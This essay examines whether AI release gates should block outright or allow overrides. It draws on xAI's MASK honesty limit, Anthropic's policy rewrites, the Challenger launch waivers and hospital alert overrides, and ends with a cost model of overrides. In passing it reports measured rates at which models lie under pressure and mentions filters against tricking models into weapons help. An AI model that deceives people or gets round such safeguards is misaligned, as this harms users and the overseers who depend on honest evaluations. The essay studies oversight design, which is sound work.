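# When AI release gates should block outright and when they should allow overrides

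## What a release gate is and how it can be overridden

A release gate is a check with a stated condition that an AI model must meet before a given step, such as use inside the company that built it or release to the public. The idea comes from ordinary software development, where new code must pass automated tests before it goes live. In 2023, developers of the most capable systems, known as frontier models, began publishing safety policies that included gates. By December 2025, twelve companies had such policies, and nine of them set conditions for halting a release, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

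The designer of a release gate has to decide what happens when a model fails it. Either the release stops until the model passes, or someone may override the gate, which means deciding to proceed in that one case despite the failure. Few people want every gate to allow overrides or every gate to forbid them, and the disagreement is over which gates should allow them.

### One gate and its parts

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, once had a gate with an unusually plain number in it. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI (2025) described numeric thresholds for two kinds of risk, malicious use and loss of control. One of them concerned honesty. The company would deploy a model only if it lied in fewer than one in two cases on MASK, a test of whether a model reports its beliefs faithfully under pressure to lie.

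Three months later, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 0.49 for the version that reasons before it answers and 0.46 for the version that answers directly. Both passed, but the reasoning version was only one percentage point under the limit. MASK has 1,000 questions, and the statistical error of such a rate on a sample of that size is about 1.6 percentage points, which is larger than that margin.

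Suppose the result had been 0.51. The model is finished and customers expect it next week, but this result fails the limit. Someone at the company could hold the model back and retrain it, release it and write down why, or conclude that the test or the limit was wrong. Five parts of the gate determine which of these choices are allowed and who can make them: the measurement, the limit, the required condition, the decision-maker and the exception path.

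The measurement is the procedure that produces the number. For MASK, testers put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, ask for its belief in a separate setting, and compare the two answers. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. Testers can run a test incorrectly. In the Grok 4.1 card, for example, xAI disclosed that the refusal results in its earlier cards came from English prompts only, although the test covers six languages. Testers can also choose a test that doesn't measure the risk that matters most. A post on the forum LessWrong, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, objected that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk", meaning the danger of an AI system pursuing aims of its own with disastrous results. If that is right, strictly enforcing the honesty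 gate would have done very little to reduce that danger.

The limit is the point on the scale where the gate's decision changes. A careful designer sets it with a safety margin. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for such a margin, to allow for weak testing and for abilities that appear after the test, and that companies often leave none. A margin of two points would have blocked the release of the reasoning version of Grok 4.1.

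The required condition is what must be true before the step can go ahead, and a model can sometimes meet it even after crossing a limit. Many company policies use a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company must apply stronger safeguards. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), allowed deployment if the model was far enough below the threshold, or if it had crossed the threshold but the matching safeguards were in place. Ziosi and colleagues contrast these escalating safeguards with the tripwire in Meta's policy, where the stated outcome is "do not release" or "stop development".

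Even a numeric gate usually needs a decision-maker, the person or group who declares the condition met. In its June 2026 framework, xAI (2026) made evaluations a precondition for public release, but added that the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

An exception path allows a release to go ahead when it does not meet the gate's condition. The exception process is the set of rules for using that path: who may override the gate, on what grounds, for how long, and what the company records and reviews afterwards. The sentence that set xAI's honesty limit in 2025 does not specify who, if anyone, may waive it, so one reader could conclude that nobody may and another that the chief executive may do so at will.

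### Where gates sit

A company can place gates during a model's training, before its own staff use the model, before a limited release to selected customers, and before public release. A gate at public release comes too late to prevent some harms, such as the theft of an unreleased dangerous model. OpenAI's policy, in the version METR compared, therefore requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the highest capability level, whether or not the company plans to release it.

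Ziosi and colleagues point out that companies often use their most advanced systems in-house first, yet outsiders know far less about how they decide on internal use than about how they decide on public release. A limited release lets a company learn from a small group of users while it can still withdraw access, so a mistake is easier to undo than with a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) anyone can download.

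### How hard is a hard stop?

Gates also differ in how much it takes to get past them. From weakest to strongest, the main designs are these:

1. A notice. The result appears in a report and nothing has to follow.
2. A warning that the user can dismiss. The user has to close it but need not decide or explain anything.
3. A warning that needs a reason. The user writes a justification and carries on.
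4. Approval by a second person, such as a pharmacist who must agree before a doctor's order goes through.
5. Approval by an independent body, which does not answer to the people who want the release.
6. No exception. The release waits until the model meets the condition.

Real gates mix these designs. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), a proposal for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, assigns each metric one of three modes: observe, review or block. A failed "observe" metric never affects the decision, a failed "review" metric sends the case to a person, and a single blocked item blocks the entire test run. The team that runs the gate can choose the mode for most metrics, but failures on a fixed list always block.

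*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) gives the main engineering reason for letting one failure outweigh all other results. A readiness score that averages many tests can make an agent with a critical safety failure look fit for release. The paper's hard block rules cap the score whenever one of the listed defects appears. The block ends once the developer has fixed the defect.

A single framework can block some failures outright and leave others to judgment. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) gives an example of each. In the first, a model treats one language group unfairly. The system blocks the release, and a reviewer may approve it only after the model goes through the gate again and passes. In the second, the model would exceed its carbon budget. The system may slow the service down instead of blocking it, and the platform owner records the trade-offs and signs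 the release record. These are worked examples, not results from a deployed system, but they show that few changes are needed to turn one design into the other.

The vocabulary comes largely from hospital software. A soft stop there is usually a warning that the clinician can acknowledge and pass, but definitions of a hard stop vary. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, a study of how hospitals and clinics adapted to a state law, defines it as an alert that the prescriber must respond to before moving forward, which could mean just ticking a box. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* sets a higher bar, letting the clinician continue only after a significant step, such as consulting a pharmacist or specialist. Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), in a systematic review of hard stops in electronic health records, count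 a stop as hard if the user cannot proceed at all, or can proceed only when a third party lifts it.

The Powers definition is the most useful of these for AI releases because it shows that whether a stop is hard depends on whom it binds. A stop that a pharmacist can lift is hard for the doctor and soft for the hospital. Similarly, a failed test might be final for the engineer who wants to ship a model, while the chief executive can accept the risk and go ahead. A hard block is a gate that the person facing it cannot pass until its condition is met, so the label means little unless that person is specified. An overridable gate is one that a named person may pass even though its condition is not met.

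### Changing the rule

Even when a gate allows no exceptions, a company can get around it by changing the rule, which can have the same effect as an override. Companies need the power to amend their rules because tests go out of date and some turn out to be badly designed. All twelve policies in METR's comparison provide for updates.

xAI's honesty gate is a case in point. In April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gave a dishonesty rate of 0.27 on a modified version of MASK. In July the company, by then trading as SpaceXAI, used a regraded version in which obvious role-play no longer counted as lying. The rate fell to 0.67 per cent, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) described it as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". On the scale above, the honesty test had gone from a stop to a notice. The rate for the next model was 1.90 per cent, according to SpaceXAI's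 *Grok 4.6 Model Card*.

Every one of these scores was under the old limit, and it is reasonable not to count role-play as lying, so none of this shows that the company changed its rule to release a failing model. But after the change, a later model with a rate of 0.51 would no longer fail a pass/fail test on this measure. An override would have let through one such model and recorded who approved it, whereas the amendment applies to every later model. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* guards against quiet changes by fixing all limits in advance and requiring a documented reason for any later change.

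### False blocks and false passes

A gate can produce two kinds of error. A false block stops an acceptable release. A false pass is an unacceptable release that goes ahead, either because the gate missed the problem or because someone overrode the block. The illustrative figures below assume 100 releases, 90 acceptable and 10 unacceptable, and a gate that stops eight of the unacceptable releases and nine of the acceptable ones.

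| | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate stops the release | 9 (false blocks) | 8 | 17 |
| Gate lets it through | 81 | 2 (false passes) | 83 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The gate classifies 89 out of 100 releases correctly, but nine of its 17 stops are mistakes. This tends to happen when bad releases are rare, even with a fairly good test. People who mostly see mistaken stops may learn to override every stop, a habit known as alert fatigue.

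Suppose a manager can override the gate, and releases seven of the nine good models it blocked but also two of the eight bad ones. Seven of the nine overrides are appropriate overrides, meaning that independent reviewers later judge them justified. False blocks fall from nine to two, and false passes rise from two to four. Since the company gains seven good releases and two bad ones, allowing overrides is worthwhile only if a false pass does less than three and a half times as much harm as a false block. That may well be true for a tactless chatbot, but it is not true for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. If the manager overrides every block, there are no false blocks and ten false passes, and the gate no longer prevents any release.

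*AgentAssay* (2026) defines a deployment gate for AI agents with three possible outputs: deploy, block and manual review. A clear failure blocks the release. An inconclusive result goes to manual review, as does a test suite that passes but covers too little of the agent's behaviour. The gate's designer sets an upper bound for each kind of error, and lowering both bounds at once generally takes more test runs.

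### Why look at hospitals and aircraft?

AI companies have produced little data on how well people use a power to override. Medicine and aviation have far more. Hospital software warns clinicians about dangerous orders and lets them override some of the warnings, but not all. Aircraft manufacturers have had to decide how far pilots may override envelope protection, the flight-control software that keeps an aircraft within limits of speed, angle and load. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* makes a similar comparison, judging company policies against practice in nuclear power, aviation and finance.

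The main difference is that hospital software shows clinicians the same kinds of warning again and again. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites an estimate that clinicians override between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. Researchers can therefore collect thousands of comparable decisions and check how many were sound.

Frontier releases are few, and each differs from the last. The four Grok cards from 4.1 to 4.6 used three different versions of the same honesty test, so even one company's results on one measure are not directly comparable across all its releases. Ziosi and colleagues note that the relevant historical data for loss of control do not exist. In aviation, an outside authority, the US Federal Aviation Administration, sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic accidents, whereas AI developers largely set their own limits. Evidence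 from hospitals and cockpits can therefore show a good deal about how people respond to automated warnings to stop, but the override rates and the right place to set the limit do not carry over to AI releases.

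## The case for blocks that no one can override

In the example of 100 releases, the manager who could override the gate was right seven times out of nine. Supporters of hard blocks doubt that a company can count on even that accuracy, because the manager decides with a finished model waiting and a launch date announced. They want nobody to be able to override the gate for the most serious failures, much as an Airbus pilot cannot normally fly past certain limits. Besides launch pressure, they cite irreversible harm, the way one exception leads to another, and whether outsiders can trust the gate.

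### Deciding before the pressure arrives

People tend to judge worse when a launch is close, which is one reason to settle the rule early. Precommitment can also help when judgment is good. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), a paper on economic policy, showed that a well-informed policymaker who picks the best action at every date can still get a worse result than one who follows a fixed rule. The problem, which economists call time inconsistency, is that the best plan today includes a later step that will no longer look best when the time comes.

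One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody ought to build. If the government would never pay for dams there, sensible people would live elsewhere. But they know that once the houses exist, the government's best remaining choice will be to protect them, so they build there and the government pays for the dams.

The same thing can happen with a release. Suppose that building a safeguard during development costs a company 3 units, releasing the model without it carries an expected harm of 5, and delaying a finished model to add it costs 8. If the safeguard is missing on launch day, a sensible chief executive overrides the gate, because 5 is less than 8. The development team, whose bonuses depend on speed, can predict this months earlier, so it skips the safeguard and the company accepts the expected harm of 5. If nobody could override the gate, the team would know that a missing safeguard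 meant a missed launch, so it would build the safeguard at a cost of 3 and the launch would not be delayed.

In Kydland and Prescott's two-period model, a rule and discretion lead to different outcomes because of a single term. Someone who chooses a policy in the second period treats what people did in the first as fixed. The best advance plan also includes how much the expected policy changes that earlier behaviour, multiplied by how much the behaviour affects the final result. If either quantity is zero, discretion does as well as a rule.

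The argument is therefore strong for a safeguard that a team can choose to build or skip, but weak for a failure that nobody could have prepared for, such as a faulty test that no one had reason to suspect. A government can instead ban building on the flood plain, and a company can require the safeguard and check during development that the team is building it.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

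A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall published weights. No one can reverse an attack that kills thousands of people with a model's help. A false block usually just delays a release until the model passes or someone repairs the test.

Irreversible harm also removes the chance to learn from it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that high-risk industries such as aviation improved their safety practices by studying accidents. A disaster of global scale might make that impossible.

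The break-even ratio of harms in the earlier example was three and a half. If a false pass does a thousand times as much harm as a false block, the person overriding has to be right more than 999 times in 1,000 to break even. Some executives may be that accurate, but nobody could show it from a few releases a year, so a company that lets them override a block is trusting a skill it cannot check.

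Delay can do lasting harm too. A model held back for three months might have found security holes that criminals exploited in the meantime. Most releases can also be reversed. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to put hard blocks on a short list of releases rather than on all of them.

### The Challenger waivers

Supporters of hard blocks also worry that each exception that ends well makes the next one easier to grant. The best-documented case of this drift is the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in January 1986.

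The Shuttle took off with the help of two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments. Pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments and kept the burning gas inside. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced how both organisations came to accept such contact.

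On the Shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into an O-ring. Nobody reported this to the top-level review for the next flight. After more damage in early 1984, Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches at most, and pointed to a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inches missing still held. Managers approved the next launch on that margin of about five per cent. On a flight in April 1985, a ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. The backup ring held, but the gas damaged it too.

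NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, responded in July 1985 with a launch constraint. Under Marshall's rules, a constraint stood until engineers resolved the problem or there was "sufficient rationale" to conclude that it would not occur on a given flight. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, imposed the constraint but also had the authority to waive it, and he did so for six flights in a row.

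People disagreed about what the constraint required. Mulloy told the Presidential Commission that it meant presenting the data at the next flight review and checking that the damage was within past experience. Brian Russell, a manager at Thiokol, thought a launch could not proceed until everyone agreed the problem was under control, and he had not realised that this problem carried a formal constraint. The Commission found that the senior officials responsible for the launch knew nothing of the constraint or the waivers.

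In December 1985 Thiokol proposed closing the problem in Marshall's tracking system, although its engineers were still looking for a fix. When the Commission's chairman asked why, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986 Marshall staff marked the problem closed, which Mulloy said was a mistake. As a result, the records for Challenger's flight showed neither a constraint nor a waiver.

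On the evening of 27 January, forecasters expected temperatures well below freezing. Thiokol's engineers knew that cold rings were slower to seal, and they recommended against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature of the coldest launch so far. The flight history supported their recommendation, since the rings had shown heat damage on all four flights at 63 degrees or below but on only three of the 20 flights at 66 or above. But that night the managers compared only the flights with damage, which hid the pattern.

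Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, and one of them asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then recommended launching. Lund later testified that his team normally had to show that the booster was ready, but that night it had tried to prove that the booster would fail. No one had thought to invite a safety representative to the call. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, and all seven crew members died.

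A rule written earlier might have saved the Challenger crew. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that NASA would not have launched if the written criteria had included the 53-degree limit. Conditions that night violated one written criterion, because the weather was too rough in the area where ships recovered the boosters. But that criterion was only advisory, so Mulloy reported the problem and the Shuttle programme's manager went ahead.

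The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called the underlying process the normalisation of deviance. A sign of danger appeared, officials acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials accepted the risk, and the Shuttle flew. Next time, they compared the new damage with what they had accepted before instead of the original standard. In Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster*, Vaughan explains that this went on until they saw nothing unusual in accepting the failure.

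Vaughan began her research expecting to find misconduct. In Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she describes discovering that the actions the Commission considered violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules". If she is right, the drift is harder to fix, because telling managers to obey the rules on exceptions would have changed nothing.

The case still gives only limited support for hard blocks. The constraint covered the nozzle joint, but the joint that failed was a field joint, between two segments of the booster, and Marshall had recorded no constraint for it. A hard block on the nozzle problem would have grounded Challenger only if meeting the condition meant redesigning the nozzle joint. Mulloy believed that a leak test at higher pressure had dealt with the nozzle problem, and the rule accepted a good enough rationale, so he might have cleared the constraint without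 a waiver.

The Commission complained that NASA had no system forcing all levels of management to consider waivers. Its main recommendations included a new joint design, an independent safety office and a launch rate that matched NASA's resources, but not a ban on waivers.

### Promises that outsiders can rely on

The power to override a block also affects people outside the company. A developer may be willing to slow down if its rivals do, but it needs to know that they will really stop. Kydland and Prescott describe a similar bargain in politics. Workers who control a government might choose a constitution that prevents them from seizing capitalists' wealth, because people save more when they expect to keep their wealth, and the extra capital raises wages. A promise to use the power wisely would not have brought the workers this benefit.

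Company safety policies began with a related idea, the if-then commitment, which spread in 2023. If a model has a given dangerous capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and if they are not ready, the company delays. People who disagreed about how soon such capabilities would arrive could still agree on what to do when they did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) was an early example.

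From the start, some people read these commitments as promises to stop, whatever rivals did. Others saw them mainly as a first draft of regulation, and suggested an escape clause that would apply if a developer outside the scheme was about to build something more capable. That clause would let a developer drop its commitment just when competition is most intense.

SaferAI, the non-profit that produced *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, asks companies to commit to pausing development or deployment whenever they can't reach the required level of safeguards. It graded 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria, and the best scored 34 per cent and the median was 18 per cent. Most of the policies used wording such as "may consider" even for serious steps such as a pause. Several measured risk relative to competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry. The grades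 cover only what companies wrote down, so a cautious company with a vague policy would do badly, but outsiders can rely only on what is written. A California law sets fines of up to $1 million for a company that violates its own policy, but a regulator would struggle to prove a violation if the company had promised only to consider a step.

### When the company can rewrite the rule

All four arguments face the same objection. The company can amend the rule before the launch, perhaps with approval only from the people who wanted the override, so a block it imposes on itself is only as strict as the procedure for amending it.

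Amendments are common. Anthropic issued eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them in the last three months or so, and the February 2026 rewrite removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. A more routine change followed a lapse in the policy's first year, when Anthropic completed a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. The next version extended the interval to six months, which Anthropic said would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. The extension may well have been sensible, and Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself. But the company had missed a condition and then loosened it, and an outsider has trouble telling a sound correction of that kind from the start of a drift like NASA's.

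Supporters of hard blocks can answer that an amendment is at least harder to hide than a waiver if the company has to publish its amendments. They can also ask for rules that the company cannot change alone, such as laws. Kydland and Prescott wanted policy rules to be slow to change and simple enough that everyone would notice a departure. They suggested, for example, that Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that would take effect only after two years.

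A two-year delay is too long for AI, where xAI's honesty test went through three versions in about nine months. A shorter delay could still work if amendments never applied to a model already awaiting release. That would remove most of the temptation, because the people under launch pressure would gain nothing from changing the rule. But a good model blocked by a bad test would stay blocked. Kydland and Prescott allowed for faster changes in emergencies, but a company that copies them has to decide who can declare one, because a chief executive with that power could override the gate.

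## The case for gates that a responsible person can override

Supporters of overridable gates would let a named person declare that emergency, provided the decision goes on the record. They accept that a chief executive may judge badly just before a launch, but they think a rule written by people who had never seen the model can lead to a worse decision. They also think a company with no open way to make exceptions will make them in secret. Boeing has traditionally taken a similar view of its airliners, leaving the final decision to the pilot.

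The fullest statement of this case comes from Anthropic, which worked under a strict written policy for more than two years before removing its commitment to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, gives a mostly sympathetic analysis of the change.

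### Cases the rule did not foresee

Anthropic's original gates were if-then rules, so testers had to determine whether a model had a dangerous ability. When it published the rewritten rules in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said its fixed capability levels had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the science of testing could not settle whether they had crossed it. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity".

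Its example was a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. The quick tests mostly measure knowledge, and once Anthropic's models passed most of them, the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But a model that answers questions well may still be little help in a laboratory, so the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic therefore supported a wet-lab trial, which tests how people perform real laboratory work. The trial's results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

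Two studies published that same month differ on how much AI helps novices with biology. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on problems at a computer, and access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), novices did the work in a laboratory. Only four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, against five of the 76 who had just the internet. With so few successes, the data fit anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI raising it more than two and a half times. Among those who stayed for the whole study, 80 per cent of the AI group succeeded at one step, growing cells, against 63 per cent of the internet-only group. The models in the trial were already more than six months old.

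Whoever writes a hard block has to decide how it treats inconclusive evidence like this. A gate that requires strong evidence of low risk would stop every model once the quick tests are no longer reassuring, perhaps for years, while a gate that blocks only on strong evidence of high risk would let every model through over the same period. By Karnofsky's account, Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the biological risk was low, and more than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Supporters of overrides want a person to weigh the evidence in such cases, because either default could be badly wrong.

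Anthropic did not need an override in this case, though. It treated the threshold as crossed and applied the safeguards, which it could do without undue burden. A hard block can include the same default. Uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold is a reason for an override only when the required safeguards are too burdensome or do not yet exist.

A rule can also set the threshold in the wrong place. Anthropic's first policy required stricter safeguards automatically once a model could copy itself and keep running without human help. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), by October 2024 the company no longer thought this ability, at the level it had set, called for those safeguards. Reaching the threshold would instead prompt more testing. Anthropic has also revised its threshold for automated AI research more than once.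 One question was whether a model counts as dramatically speeding up progress if the overall pace stays constant but would have slowed without the model. Anthropic decided in July 2026 that it does not. It is hard to settle such questions before they come up, but Anthropic corrected both thresholds by amending the policy. An override would have helped only if the mistake had surfaced while a finished model was waiting for release.

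### What a blocked release costs

While a new model is blocked, customers keep using the old one. Suppose attackers get past the old model's safeguards in 10 of every 1,000 attempts, and the replacement's in 4. If the limit for new models is 3, a hard block keeps customers on a model that attackers get past 2.5 times as often. The same problem arises when an update closes a security hole but fails an unrelated test, such as one for politeness in one language. In both cases, a person looking at the whole situation could see that the block does more harm than good.

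Whoever writes the gate could prevent the first mistake by having it compare each new model with the one it replaces, but they have to think of this beforehand. Comparing the number of successful attacks also isn't enough, because four successful attacks on a far more capable new model could do more damage than ten on the old one.

Delaying a release also postpones whatever good the model would have done. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He still argues for slowing AI development, because he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent the time on safety research. On that view, the value of a delay depends on whether anyone uses the time to fix something.

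Karnofsky also sees a less obvious drawback in the demands on safety staff's attention. Anthropic's policy emphasised preventing the theft of model weights, so its security staff put much of their effort into measures such as limiting how fast data can leave the company's systems. Karnofsky thought this was a reasonable bet, but he worried that it had crowded out many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected against a wider range of attacks. He would judge a safety measure by how much risk it removes relative to the trouble it causes, and he fears that measures that cause a lot of trouble for little reduction in risk turn people against safety work in general.

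Karnofsky also credits the same policy with a success. Anthropic built filters that make it much harder to trick its models into helping with chemical and biological weapons, and he doubts it would have done so without the written requirement. He attributes the success to a target that was ambitious but achievable. Supporters of hard blocks can fairly point out that the requirement also looked binding at the time.

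### If only one developer stops

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment mainly because of competition. It argues that if one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", as quoted by Futurism. According to Semafor, the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulators' help. In its policy, Anthropic adds that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen".

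The argument depends on how much the careful developer can reduce the risk from other developers by staying at the frontier. Suppose, using invented numbers, that other developers' models pose 10 units of risk and the careful developer's next release would add 2. If staying at the frontier lets it improve the others' practices and cut their risk to 7, the total is 9 if it releases and 10 if it pauses. If its influence removes only 1 unit, releasing leaves a total of 11, so it should pause.

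Nobody has measured that influence. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had won them over. He says those companies then became much more interested in the practice. But he also writes that a company that isn't in the lead can still have some of this influence, so a pause would not destroy all of it.

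The argument also requires that rivals would carry on. Axios described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In that game both players would rather stop together than race, so an enforceable agreement helps them both. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) had already proposed one. A developer whose model failed certain tests would pause, and the others would hear of it and pause related work too. Karnofsky doubts that the game fits because he believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, in which case they would turn down any offer to stop together.

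The competition argument may still hold for a halt of a year or more, but it is a poor reason to override a block that a month of repairs would lift. In November 2026 Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes his view that this is "very substantial" when leading US companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. A leading developer can evidently stop alone for some weeks.

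People also disagree about how others would react to a pause. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have led to joint action. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Karnofsky expects a lone pause to backfire while the evidence is ambiguous, because the company would look alarmist and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He doesn't rule out a lone pause in other circumstances, but he doesn't want a company to promise one in advance.

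The most serious objection is that the competition argument can justify almost any release. In the example, the developer's influence removed 30 per cent of its rivals' risk. If those rivals posed 100 units of risk instead of 10, the same influence would remove 30 units and so justify a release that added 29. The argument therefore lets a careful company add more risk when its rivals are more reckless, and each company can reason this way about the rest. A marginal-risk clause, which allows weaker safeguards because other developers' models already pose the risk, makes this reasoning part of the rules. Anyone who uses the argument to justify an override should at least have to state the absolute risk the release adds.

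### Rules that nobody can keep

Anthropic's old policy pointed towards safeguards that the company came to think it could not build alone. The highest level of security was meant to stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model, and Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND that calls this standard "currently not possible". Karnofsky saw no way to reach the security he thought the policy implied in time without a pause, or something close to one, that could last for years. Anthropic considered defining its higher levels so that it could easily comply, but concluded that this would defeat their purpose.

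An impossible requirement can distort people's judgment before anyone breaks it. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold would force the company to halt, everyone involved has a reason to find that it hasn't. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure of this kind to judge that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. If he is right about the pressure, a hard block can bias the evaluations it relies on, and outsiders would see only that the model passed.

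Williams and Freund describe three options for a company in this position. It could keep the pause commitment and pause, which in Anthropic's view would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment but use the escape clause in a footnote of the old policy to go ahead when competitors lacked similar safeguards. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why, and publish more about its risks. They prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than "commitments that won't be followed in practice". They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they thought the change gave up less than it seemed to. But they concede that it makes a release with unacceptable risk more likely, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without becoming more open.

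Their reasoning supports open exceptions only up to a point. They reject the second option, which is the closest to an override, because the company would be tempted to argue that its release added little risk even when it added a lot. An exception process can therefore distort risk assessment just as a hard block can. Anthropic chose an amendment instead.

Karnofsky considered keeping the old rule until the company had to invoke the escape clause, but decided against it because staff would have had to work from two incompatible plans. He also expected that invoking the clause would alarm nobody, and that other companies would learn they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. But a recorded exception would have kept the original standard visible and shown that one model fell short of it. Some critics commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argue that if the commitment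 had always depended on what competitors did, Anthropic should have said so from the start.

### The person who signs

The case for overrides assumes that a responsible person makes the decision, but whoever can override a gate usually gains from the launch. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes this point about Amodei, who proposed how fast the industry should go while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf's complaint does not depend on bad faith. A sincere executive with a great deal to gain can still misjudge an ambiguous test, which is the kind of test where supporters of overrides want human judgment.

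Anthropic's current policy bars outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company, but leaves the final decision in most cases to its chief executive and safety officer. Williams and Freund describe the result as a company "grading its own homework". Supporters of overrides can answer that the power to override should go to someone with no stake in the launch date. Anthropic says no well-established organisations yet exist even to review its risk reports, a less demanding job than deciding on a release. Williams and Freund reply that the company could help create such organisations by committing now to work with them.

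## The case for deciding gate by gate

Supporters of hard blocks and supporters of overrides tend to have different kinds of gate in mind. A hard block is easiest to defend when a model might help someone build a biological weapon, and an override is easiest to defend when a security update fails a politeness test. A third position is that a company should decide separately for each gate, based on how much harm a false pass would do, how reliable the measurement is, and how well the person with the power to override can tell good releases from bad ones.

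Deciding gate by gate leads to a block that not even the chief executive can lift for some gates, and to the conclusion that others shouldn't stop anything, so it is less of a compromise than it sounds.

### A model of one stopped release

The model below is an illustration, not a result from the literature, and its numbers are invented. It begins when a gate has just stopped a release, and it compares a hard block with a gate that a reviewer may override. It uses five quantities:

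- p is the chance that the stopped release is unacceptable.
- L is the loss if an unacceptable release goes ahead.
- C is the cost of blocking an acceptable release.
- a is the chance that the reviewer overrides the gate when the release is acceptable.
- b is the chance that the reviewer overrides the gate when the release is unacceptable.

Under a hard block the company never suffers L, but it pays C whenever the stopped release was acceptable, so its expected loss is (1 − p)C. A reviewer who can override saves some of that cost by releasing good models, and the average saving is a(1 − p)C. The same reviewer lets through some bad models, at an average cost of bpL. Leaving aside the cost of the review itself, allowing overrides is better when

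a(1 − p)C > bpL

A company can rarely observe a and b directly, but it can sometimes ask independent reviewers what share of past overrides were appropriate. If q is that share, then q/(1 − q) is the number of appropriate overrides for each bad one, which equals a(1 − p) divided by bp. The condition becomes

q/(1 − q) > L/C

When 60 per cent of overrides are appropriate, there are three good ones for every two bad ones, so allowing overrides is worthwhile only if L is less than 1.5 times C. At 95 per cent the limit is 19 times C, and at 99 per cent it is 99 times. An improvement of only four percentage points, from 95 to 99 per cent, raises the limit more than fivefold because it cuts the number of bad overrides by four-fifths.

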